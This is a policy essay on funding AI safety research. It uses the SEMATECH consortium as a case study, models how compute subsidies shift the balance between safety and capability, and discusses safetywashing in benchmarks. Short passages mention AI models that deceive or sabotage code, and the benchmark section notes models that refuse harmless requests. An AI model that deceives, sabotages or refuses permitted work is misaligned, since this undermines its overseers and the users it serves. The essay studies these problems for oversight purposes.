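Interpretability methods have spread too, although the commercial reward is less obvious. In 2023 Anthropic and a separate group of researchers each published work applying sparse autoencoders to language models, and Google DeepMind later used the method for Gemma Scope. Researchers have also taken some knowledge with them when they changed employers. Chris Olah worked on OpenAI's studies of circuits before he co-founded Anthropic, where he continued this research.

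Tools may spread more easily than training methods because a better training method helps the public only if the companies that train models use it. Evaluators can use Inspect or Petri on any model they can access, without persuading its developer to change it. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, uses Petri alongside its own software.

These examples may make developers look more open than they are, because outsiders can't see the methods developers don't publish. Suppose a developer makes 100 useful safety findings and publishes 20, and rivals adopt 10 of those. An outsider would see that rivals used half of the published findings, but not that this was only a tenth of the total. This problem doesn't arise with a publicly funded supplier that must publish all its research.

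Developers also withhold much of what outsiders need to check or extend published work, including model parameters and internal tools such as Anthropic's Garçon. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Safety researchers could have used that reasoning to look for signs of deception.

Requiring subsidised developers to publish their findings would make their methods public, but not necessarily their models. Without access to the model, outsiders couldn't repeat an experiment like Anthropic's on the unreleased Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint.

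## What happened when SEMATECH moved money to suppliers

SEMATECH began in 1987 as a consortium of American chipmakers to develop manufacturing methods together. By 1990 it planned to spend about half its budget on outside research, mostly at the companies that supplied its members with equipment and materials. The US government eventually contributed about $850m, according to the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), which records a talk by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel. The members, who competed with each other, decided largely by themselves to move money to suppliers, and there is enough data for economists to have studied some of the results.

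### The change of direction

In 1979, nine of the world's ten largest makers of chipmaking equipment were American, but by 1989 only four were. These figures come from *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. American companies' share of lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, fell from 71% in 1983 to 29% in 1988. Japanese companies were also overtaking American ones in chips, and the Defense Department feared that its weapons would come to depend on foreign suppliers.

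Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, joined SEMATECH. Congress gave it $100m a year, which the members matched. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1m and a maximum of $15m. A company with $50m in chip sales therefore paid 2%, and one with $5bn paid 0.3%.

SEMATECH first planned to do more than 80% of its research itself. It would run two production lines at its own factory in Texas, one based on IBM's memory-chip technology and the other on AT&T's, and pass the results to members. Moore said this worked badly, partly because some members expected to receive the next generation of technology while others expected joint research on manufacturing.

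SEMATECH then began to pay suppliers. *SEMATECH 1990* (Mayer, 1990), a report for the council that advised the government on the consortium, puts outside research at 20% of the budget in 1988, 30% in 1989 and a planned 53% in 1990. GAO puts the planned share at about 60%, but the $137m it reports is 53% of the $260m budget that Mayer gives, so "about half" is a safer estimate.

By June 1990, SEMATECH had awarded 22 contracts to develop new equipment and materials and 13 to improve existing equipment. It aimed to pay 30% of the cost of development projects and 10% of the cost of improvements, with suppliers paying the rest. Its Texas factory became mainly a place to test suppliers' machines.

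### Why rivals could agree on suppliers

A chipmaker's manufacturing process helps it beat its rivals, so it has good reason not to share its best methods. Equipment was easier to discuss because SEMATECH's members bought many of the same machines. Moore said SEMATECH realised that one central organisation could do much of the work of improving equipment. One thorough test of a new machine could replace 14 similar tests, and the members could still compete on how they used the machine.

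The members also shared a fear of relying on foreign suppliers. Chipmakers told the government that several Japanese companies had delivered advanced equipment to American customers at least two years late. Some foreign suppliers had links to the members' strongest competitors, so members didn't want to show those suppliers their designs for new chips. No single member could afford to keep an American supplier in business in every equipment category.

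The large members gained most from the new plan. Mayer explains that they already had advanced processes and wanted good American tools, while smaller members still wanted the processes. LSI Logic and Micron withdrew in 1992 and Harris in 1993. All three complained that SEMATECH was giving cash to equipment companies instead of developing processes for advanced chips.

Funding suppliers also tempted companies to stay outside the consortium, let the members pay, and buy the improved equipment afterwards. SEMATECH at first made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members any equipment it had helped develop. Non-members and suppliers objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. Members kept the right to buy new equipment six to nine months before anyone else. Early access gives companies a reason to contribute, but it delays the benefit to everyone else.

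### What the suppliers expected

GAO interviewed executives from 31 of the 142 companies in SEMI/SEMATECH, an association of suppliers that worked with the consortium. Executives from 28 of them supported the programme, but 16 doubted that it would significantly strengthen the American supply industry. Some thought SEMATECH had too little money. A more basic complaint was that chipmakers treated suppliers badly. Executives at 23 companies said chipmakers did not involve them in planning, and executives at 21 said chipmakers did not share data on how the equipment performed.

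Eleven of the 13 companies with contracts rated their benefits from SEMATECH as good or excellent, compared with seven of the 18 without contracts. Nine of the 11 companies with development contracts said the projects had sped up or expanded their research. These opinions came from people who may have hoped for more money, and GAO collected them before most of the projects had finished. GAO suggested that Congress continue the funding only if the chipmakers kept a promise to work more closely with suppliers.

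### Whether members spent less on research

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations for why chipmakers joined SEMATECH. If members joined to commit themselves to research that each would otherwise have left to its rivals, their total research spending should have risen. If they joined to share research they would otherwise have duplicated, it should have fallen.

The case for sharing depends on how useful the consortium's work is to each member. Irwin and Klenow describe a company's "effective" research as

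*E* = *I* + (1 + *m*)*θS*,

where *I* is its own research, *S* is the total that members pay into the consortium, and *m* is the government's contribution for each dollar from members. The factor *θ* is the value to the company of a dollar of consortium research, compared with a dollar of its own.

Suppose 14 members each pay $7m, the government matches the total, and *θ* is 0.1. The consortium then spends $196m, which is worth $19.6m of research to each member. A member can cut its own research by that amount without losing any knowledge, saving $12.6m after its $7m fee. Without the government's money, membership would still be worth $9.8m, more than the fee. Irwin and Klenow therefore argue that sharing does not justify a subsidy, because companies gain from sharing even without one.

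A study of 71 companies from 1970 to 1993, six of which had belonged to SEMATECH, compared members' research spending with that of non-members. It allowed for each company's age, its usual and recent spending, and conditions that affected the whole industry in a given year. Membership lowered research spending by about 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points as a share of sales. Using a middle value of 1.4 points and the members' 1991 sales of $20.7bn, the study estimated a fall of about $300m a year. It found no clear effect on investment or productivity.

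This estimate proved fragile. Flamm and Wang found in *SEMATECH Revisited* that the published table had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. When they reran the data, one result that Irwin and Klenow had published as a fall of 1.04 points was only 0.01, though the equivalent result that gave larger companies more weight remained at 1.53. The comparison group was also poor. All six members were chipmakers with a broad range of products, but only five of the 65 non-members were, and 12 companies in the sample didn't make or design chips.

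Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research somewhat, but their estimates varied too much to support a precise figure.

They also rejected the idea that lower spending would show a subsidy to be unnecessary. Shared research can make further private research worthwhile. Suppose two companies each need $10m of preliminary work before they can spend $5m on different products, and each product would earn $12m. Alone, neither company would start, because it would lose $3m. If they split one preliminary project, each spends $10m and earns $12m, so both go ahead. A rise or fall in total spending is therefore weak evidence of whether the public money was worth it. Irwin and Klenow (1996) themselves accept in *Sematech* that knowledge spreading from one chipmaker to another may justify government support.

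### Gains to members, suppliers and outsiders

Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan calculated the rate of return to SEMATECH's members from a sample of projects completed by April 1993. Flamm and Wang point out that Link and his colleagues did not estimate the return to society or the effect on members' own research. The sample may also have left out some expensive failures because it included only completed projects. This method can help a company decide whether to pay its membership fee, but a government also needs to know what suppliers, customers and non-members gained.

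In his 1996 dissertation, John Horrigan studied how stock prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Researchers treat an unusual rise in a company's value after an announcement as a sign that investors expect it to profit. Flamm and Wang report that the announcements had a strong positive effect on members such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, which made computers as well as chips, but little effect on members that mainly made chips, such as Intel. One possible reason is that competition forces chipmakers to pass on savings from better equipment to their customers. Horrigan also found some evidence that non-members gained, which is consistent with suppliers selling improved machines to members and non-members alike.

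If SEMATECH made suppliers stronger, they might have done more research of their own. Flamm and Wang compared equipment companies that had joined the suppliers' association with others that hadn't. When they gave larger companies more weight, they estimated that membership raised research spending by 1.07 percentage points of sales. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 3.6, so the study can't show whether suppliers' research rose or fell. They also counted every member of the association as a participant, including companies with no contract, so they could have missed an effect on those that received money.

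The members' behaviour is better evidence that SEMATECH was useful to them. Federal funding ended by mutual agreement in 1996, and the remaining members then contributed more than before. This shows the work was worth paying for, but they might have paid for some of it without a subsidy. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced Moore's talk, thought the consortium probably wouldn't have formed without the government, because federal involvement made companies afraid of being left out.

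### What else revived the industry

American companies had 43% of the world chip market in 1988, compared with 46% for Japanese companies. By 1994 the Americans had 48% and the Japanese 36%, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act* by CSIS, an American think tank that views SEMATECH favourably. American equipment makers had caught up with their Japanese competitors by 1992.

The payments to suppliers can't have started this recovery. Irwin and Klenow's data show American chip companies' profits rising from 1988, but Mayer reports that SEMATECH had only three research contracts in place at the end of June 1989. New machines then needed time to reach factories.

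Several other changes came at the right time:

- The dollar had fallen sharply, which made American products cheaper abroad. If the dollar falls from 200 yen to 130, a $1m machine costs a Japanese buyer 130m yen instead of 200m.
- A 1986 trade agreement stopped Japanese companies from selling chips below cost and required Japan to open its market. President Reagan imposed sanctions when Japan didn't comply.
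- The market shifted from memory chips, where Japanese companies were strongest, towards microprocessors, where Intel was.
- New chipmakers in South Korea bought American equipment.

SEMATECH may still have contributed to the later gains. One of its executives said a project with Semi-Gas Systems made the company's gas equipment ten times purer and put it at least two years ahead of its competitors. CSIS also cites a consultancy's finding that better equipment helped cut Japan's advantage in yield, the share of chips that work, from 50% in 1985 to 9% in 1991. But SEMATECH did not exist for the first two of those years, so it can't explain the whole improvement. None of the econometric studies separates the effect of moving money to suppliers from that of SEMATECH's other work, such as setting standards and bringing engineers together.

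### The American supply chain that never came

SEMATECH wanted at least one world-class American producer of each major type of chipmaking equipment. It allocated roughly half of its outside research budget for 1990 to lithography, where American companies had lost the most ground. Its most expensive project was to improve a lithography machine made by GCA, a struggling American company. SEMATECH bought 14 of the machines and put them in four members' factories so that GCA could learn how they performed in production. GCA closed despite the investment, which CSIS puts at $75m in total.

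Successful suppliers did not necessarily stay American-owned. In April 1990 the owner of Semi-Gas announced a deal to sell it to a Japanese company, Nippon Sanso. SEMATECH's members were willing to subsidise American suppliers, but they had to buy the machines that made the best chips, so they were using more and more Japanese equipment in their most advanced factories.

SEMATECH began working with foreign chipmakers in 1995 and later admitted them as members. CSIS considers the attempt to rely only on domestic companies a failure, and notes that the 2022 US chip subsidies allowed for cooperation with allied countries.

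### How far the case applies to AI safety

Frontier developers resemble SEMATECH's members in one important way: they guard their training methods, but they could all use the same testing software and secure facilities. If six developers each paid $15m a year, SEMATECH's maximum fee, and governments matched it, the total would be $180m a year, about twice what the Institute for Progress thinks the American testing centre needs.

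AI developers have less reason to want stricter safety tests than chipmakers have to want better machines. A chipmaker with a better machine makes more money because more of its chips work, whereas a developer that adopts a stricter test may have to delay a model. A safety consortium that relied on members' fees might therefore shift towards tools that help sell products, or lose its members. It would probably need permanent public funding or a law that requires the tests.

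Control is another difference. Everyone on SEMATECH's technical boards came from its member companies, and the government's representative on its main board had no vote. This made sense for equipment because the members were the customers and knew what they needed. If AI developers had the same power over evaluators, they would choose the tests that the public uses to judge them. A safety consortium could take developers' money and technical advice but let outsiders choose the tests.

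SEMATECH's suppliers, like evaluators, depended on their customers for information, and funding alone wasn't enough to get chipmakers to share it. A government that helps pay for evaluation could follow GAO's advice and continue funding only if developers give evaluators access to their models.

SEMATECH's results were also easier to check than those of AI safety research. A factory can count working chips before and after it installs a new machine, but nobody can count the disasters a safety test has prevented. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. That timescale would suit work on better testing software, but not research into entirely new ways of controlling AI.

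SEMATECH aimed to help American companies beat Japanese ones, so it had a reason to delay sales of new equipment to outsiders. A government that pays for safety tests wants foreign developers to use them too, so it should avoid an early-access rule like SEMATECH's. It also has less need for an all-domestic supply chain, except for tests that involve secret information about weapons.

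## Does a subsidy buy safety or capability?

Public money could pay for a lot of new safety research and still leave AI more dangerous if that research also helped developers build more capable models. A capability externality is an increase in what AI systems can do that comes from work paid for as safety research. The risk is clearest with computing power, because the same chips can be used to test a safeguard or train a more capable model.

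### A race between developers who divide their compute

Jensen, with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, built a mathematical model of developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer uses *X*ₚ of compute for performance and *X*ₛ for safety, it gets

*p* = *BX*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *AX*ₛ^*α* · *p*^(−*θ*),

where *p* is performance and *s* is safety. *B* and *A* measure how much performance and safety the developer gets from a given amount of compute. A 1% increase in *X*ₚ raises performance by about *β*%, and a 1% increase in *X*ₛ raises safety by about *α*% if performance stays the same.

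The last parameter, *θ*, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer adds safety compute. A high *θ* means a large safety tax, the extra cost of making a system safe. If *θ* is negative, better performance makes safety easier.

Safety (*s*) here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one is *s*/(1 + *s*). If *s* is 4, the odds are 4 to 1 and the chance is 80%.

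A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance, so a developer with performance of 3 against a rival's 1 wins 75% of the time. The winner receives a prize only if there is no disaster. If there is one, every developer may also suffer a loss. Each developer chooses the amounts of compute that are best for itself, given what its rivals do. In one version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, and in the other only the winner can.

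### When cheaper compute makes everyone less safe

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

*s* = (*A*/*B*^*θ*) · *X*ₛ^*α* · *X*ₚ^(−*θβ*).

If a developer multiplies both amounts of compute by *c*, it multiplies *s* by *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). More compute therefore makes it safer if *α* is greater than *θβ*, and less safe if *α* is less than *θβ*.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the dividing line is *θ* = 1, and the developer starts with *s* = 4. It then doubles both its safety compute and its performance compute. If *θ* is 0.5, *s* rises to 4.76 and the chance of avoiding disaster goes from 80% to about 83%. If *θ* is 1.5, *s* falls to 3.36 and the chance drops to about 77%. To stay at 80% in the second case, the developer would need 2.8 times as much safety compute when it doubles its performance compute.

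Developers wouldn't necessarily keep the same split when compute became cheaper. Take two identical developers, either of which can cause a disaster, and assume that a disaster costs them only the prize. When *α* equals *β*, the best split for each of them is

*X*ₛ/*X*ₚ = 2/(1 + *s* − 2*θ*).

The ratio rises as *s* falls, so the developers respond to lower safety by giving it a larger share of their compute, but not enough to make up the loss. If *θ* is 1.5 and the price of compute halves, each developer buys about 78% more compute for performance and 105% more for safety, but its chance of avoiding disaster still falls from 80% to 78.8%.

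Jensen finds that, for identical developers, cheaper compute lowers safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and raises it if *θ* is smaller. It is uncertain which case describes real AI. Jensen cites work in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew, but notes that far less research has examined how compute affects safety than how it affects performance.

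### Subsidising one developer

A government could instead subsidize compute for a single developer. If the subsidy is so large that rivals have almost no chance of catching up, the developer can stop concentrating on performance and spend heavily on safety. As the price it pays for compute approaches zero, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100%. This result requires that the developer care only about winning. If it also benefits from having a better model even without a serious rival, it will keep putting compute into performance.

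A modest subsidy to one developer instead reduces overall safety unless *θ* is low, because the subsidised developer pushes performance further and its rival may neglect safety to keep up. Few governments could afford the very large subsidy, and even fewer would want the near-monopoly it would create.

With a modest subsidy, the better recipient depends on *θ* and on whose failures can cause a disaster, as the table shows.

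| How two developers differ | Better recipient if either can cause a disaster | Better recipient if only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| One gets more performance from its compute | The less productive one if *θ* is low, the more productive one if *θ* is high enough | The more productive one if *θ* is above −1 |
| One believes safety is much harder to achieve | No general rule | The one that believes safety is harder |
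| One would lose more in a disaster | The one with less to lose if *θ* is low, otherwise unclear | Much the same, with some exceptions |

The reason for the last row is that a reckless developer will cut safety when it falls behind, and a subsidy eases the pressure to do so. A developer that fears a disaster more won't cut safety very much even when it is behind. The result is surprising, because a government would naturally want to help the more fearful developer.

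Subsidizing the better recipient may still be less safe than subsidizing no one. In one of Jensen's examples, one developer is twice as productive as the other and a subsidy halves the price of compute. When *θ* is high, subsidizing neither developer is the safest choice.

A government that wanted to use these results would have to know how steep the tradeoff is, what each developer believes and how disasters happen. Jensen solved the model numerically for many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held in all of them, so an untested combination could be an exception. The number of developers in the model is fixed, so a subsidy can't attract a new competitor or persuade a weak one to leave. The model also assumes that each developer's safety research helps only that developer, and that developers can use subsidised compute for anything.

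### What earmarking would change

In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a short summary of the same work, Jensen says subsidies with conditions, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit, are "probably much better" than simply changing prices.

Suppose a government gives each of the two identical developers compute that it can use only for safety. The equations suggest that if the gift is no larger than the amount the developer was going to buy for safety, the developer buys that much less and nothing else changes, as with an earmarked cash grant.

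Suppose instead that the gift doubles each developer's safety compute. If *θ* is 1.5 and performance stays the same, each developer's chance of avoiding disaster rises from 80% to 85%. But better safeguards make a more powerful model less risky, so each developer buys about 27% more compute for performance, and its chance of avoiding disaster rises only to 82.6%.

Funding better safety tools would instead raise *A*, the amount of safety that every developer gets from its compute. The table compares the three policies after developers have adjusted their spending to each one. The policies would cost different amounts, so the direction of each change matters more than its size.

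| Policy | Each developer's chance of avoiding disaster if *θ* = 0.5 | If *θ* = 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| The price of all compute halves | 82.0% | 78.8% |
| Safety compute doubles and has no other use | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Tools raise *A* by 20% | 82.1% | 81.2% |

In the example, cheaper compute is the only one of these policies that can backfire. But a tool may also help developers improve performance, which raises *B*. Because safety depends on *A*/*B*^*θ*, a tool that raises *A* by 20% reduces safety if it also raises *B* by more than about 13% when *θ* is 1.5, or by more than 44% when *θ* is 0.5. A safety tool can therefore improve capability somewhat and still be worth funding, but how much is tolerable depends on *θ*.

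Earmarking also doesn't stop developers from racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing to build systems that surpass human scientists. At full speed, they put half of their compute into capability research and 5% into safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Requiring every developer to put 25% of its compute into safety lowers that chance to 53.6%. If the developers instead follow a common rule that limits capability research, it falls to 4.1%.

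The 75% is a judgement that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the other results depend on it. They illustrate how a developer can meet a safety quota and still go too fast, but they are not predictions.

### What safety benchmarks measure

A funder that wants to pay for safety has to recognise it, and the obvious way is to look at scores on safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how far such scores simply follow general capability. Their method had three steps:

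1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge.
2. They combined these into one capabilities score for each model, using the weighted sum that best separated the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 sets of scores.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order.

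The table gives some of the results. On every test, a higher score means a safer model.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting written tricks to get harmful answers | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
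| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety tests were hard to tell apart from them. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A developer could train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They also blame grant applications, because researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work if funders want safety.

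These correlations are a rough guide to where *θ* is high. Bigger models repeated fewer misconceptions without much special effort, but they also contained more knowledge about weapons. A subsidy for general computing would probably help with the first problem and worsen the second. The correlations aren't estimates of *θ*, though, because the models also differed in how much safety training they had received.

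A high correlation doesn't prove that research using the test is about capability. A researcher can apply two safety methods to the same model, which keeps its general ability roughly constant, and compare the scores. Ren and colleagues accept this but say that researchers have often ignored such norms. The correlation also depends on the measure. For calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), one common measure had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy and another only 20.1%.

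The study's models are now dated, since they all come from 2024 or earlier. The sample was also small. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 62% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

Later work gives more reason for caution about single numbers. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. One test, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions show unsafe behaviour. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on the general-knowledge exam MMLU when safe and unsafe records were given equal weight, but only 0.16 when the researchers counted just the safe records that a model correctly identified. The latter correlation had been 0.85 after the first nine models. A program that called every record unsafe would have scored 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than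 five of the 21 models tested.

Safety is also more than one quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, and finds that the benchmarks measure three separate abilities. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of whether they refuse too much, so a funder that rewarded only the first score might get models that also refuse harmless requests. Some tests measure how much harm a model could do, so a newer model can deserve a lower score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which could produce harmful material on weapon design that the much weaker GPT-2 could not.

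### Work that serves both purposes

Each of the main targets for a subsidy can serve capability as well as safety:

- Developers' research: some developers study how to supervise AI whose work people can't fully check. One method gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning. Ren and colleagues point out that this research has increasingly turned into a way to improve models' mathematics.
- Interpretability: the US National Science Foundation's 2023 programme on safe AI invited work on reverse-engineering models and on improving their performance by changing their internal logic. This is a stated aim, so it is weaker evidence than an actual gain in capability.
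- Evaluation: the creators of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, wanted to help people study how to get truthful answers from systems that know more than they do. Its correlation with capability was 77.7%, and Wang and colleagues now use it as a measure of general knowledge.
- Compute: Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use, as Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports. Chips that a subsidy bought for safety could free other chips in the pool for training.

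Some people argue that safety research has to advance capability to succeed. If future systems write code that no person can check, finding subtle sabotage in it will require an AI that would also be good at writing code. Customers may reject a safe model that is much less useful than an unsafe one. A rule against publicly funding any research that improves capability would have excluded reinforcement learning from human feedback.

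Ren and colleagues answer part of this well. They argue that if a safety problem shrinks as models become more capable, companies will probably reduce it without help, so researchers should choose problems that will remain or get worse. That is a sensible priority for public money, but it doesn't resolve the sabotage example. A better code-checker might need capabilities that developers will build anyway, while the work of making it reliable against a deceptive model might not get done. A government could fund the reliability work and leave the capabilities to the companies.

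Uncertainty about these side effects can raise the chance of catastrophe. Gan compared 13 assumptions about how safety research works, in the same 75% scenario. When safety work didn't advance capability, a fixed rule for dividing compute left the chance of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice. When some safety work might advance capability, the gap reached 5.9 points in one version of the model. Finding out whether it did would have closed the gap, but finding out whether safety research was unproductive would not. A funder might therefore do well to pay for measurements of capability alongside safety research. Gan's result comes from a small set of constant rules, so it supports funding these measurements but doesn't show how much to spend on them.

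### Conditions that restrict use

A funder can try to exclude capability research before awarding any money. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023) ruled out proposals that would raise safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. Applicants had to define the kind of safety they were aiming for and explain how they would test for it. Only universities and non-profits could apply.

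NSF and its philanthropic partners planned to spend $20m over two years. Eleven projects received $10.9m in the first year, according to the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Laboratory, whose researchers shared in two of the awards. NSF says one was a Harvard project to develop mathematical assurances that AI systems won't stray from their intended behaviour.

The exclusion was clear, but reviewers had to apply it to a description written by somebody who wanted the grant. The programme's narrow definition also left out useful work. It didn't fund research on protecting AI systems from attackers, which many people would count as safety.

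Britain's Alignment Project does more to check the work after the award. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the project normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones, and staff review a final report. Companies can apply but face extra terms. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) also refers to a £315,000 threshold for organisations under Britain's subsidy-control rules. Those rules wouldn't stop a company from using a result to build a stronger model. None of the fund's five first-stage criteria covers whether a project would increase capability, an odd omission for a fund whose donors include frontier developers.

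Funders can check some kinds of subsidized work more easily than others, and evaluation is probably the easiest to restrict to safety work. A government can order a specific test, inspect it, and keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. If it publishes the questions, as GPQA did, it gives developers a target for capability research. But outsiders can't easily check private questions for mistakes.

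When researchers receive public computing time on a national computer, its operator can withdraw their remaining hours if they change their plans, but it can't easily tell from the machine alone what the work is for. Gan cites research showing that cloud companies can distinguish training a model from running a finished one, but notes that telling safety research from capability research is harder. To do that, the operator would need project reports and occasional code inspections.

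A funder of interpretability tools can choose features that help researchers find deception or hidden triggers, but anyone can use open-source tools once they are public. The operators of a hosted service such as NDIF can refuse users, but they then have to judge what each experiment is for. Most open tools are probably still worth publishing, since independent researchers need them more than developers with their own tools do.

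It is even harder to tell what a subsidy buys when it funds a developer's own safety research. The developer can move staff, chips and findings between projects, and a result may improve capability long after the audit. Requiring the developer to publish its findings would share any capability gain with rivals. The government could ask the developer to test the same model before and after applying each method, report changes in both safety and general ability, and let an outside evaluator repeat the tests. This would reveal many side effects, but not those of an idea that the developer later used in a different model.

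Subsidies for making or buying chips in general are the hardest to restrict to safety work. A manufacturer can't know whether a customer will use a chip for safety, and even if the customer promises to, the subsidized chips can free its other chips for other work. A government that wants a chip subsidy to support safety could instead require safety features in the chip itself, which engineers can test for without tracing every hour of the chip's use.
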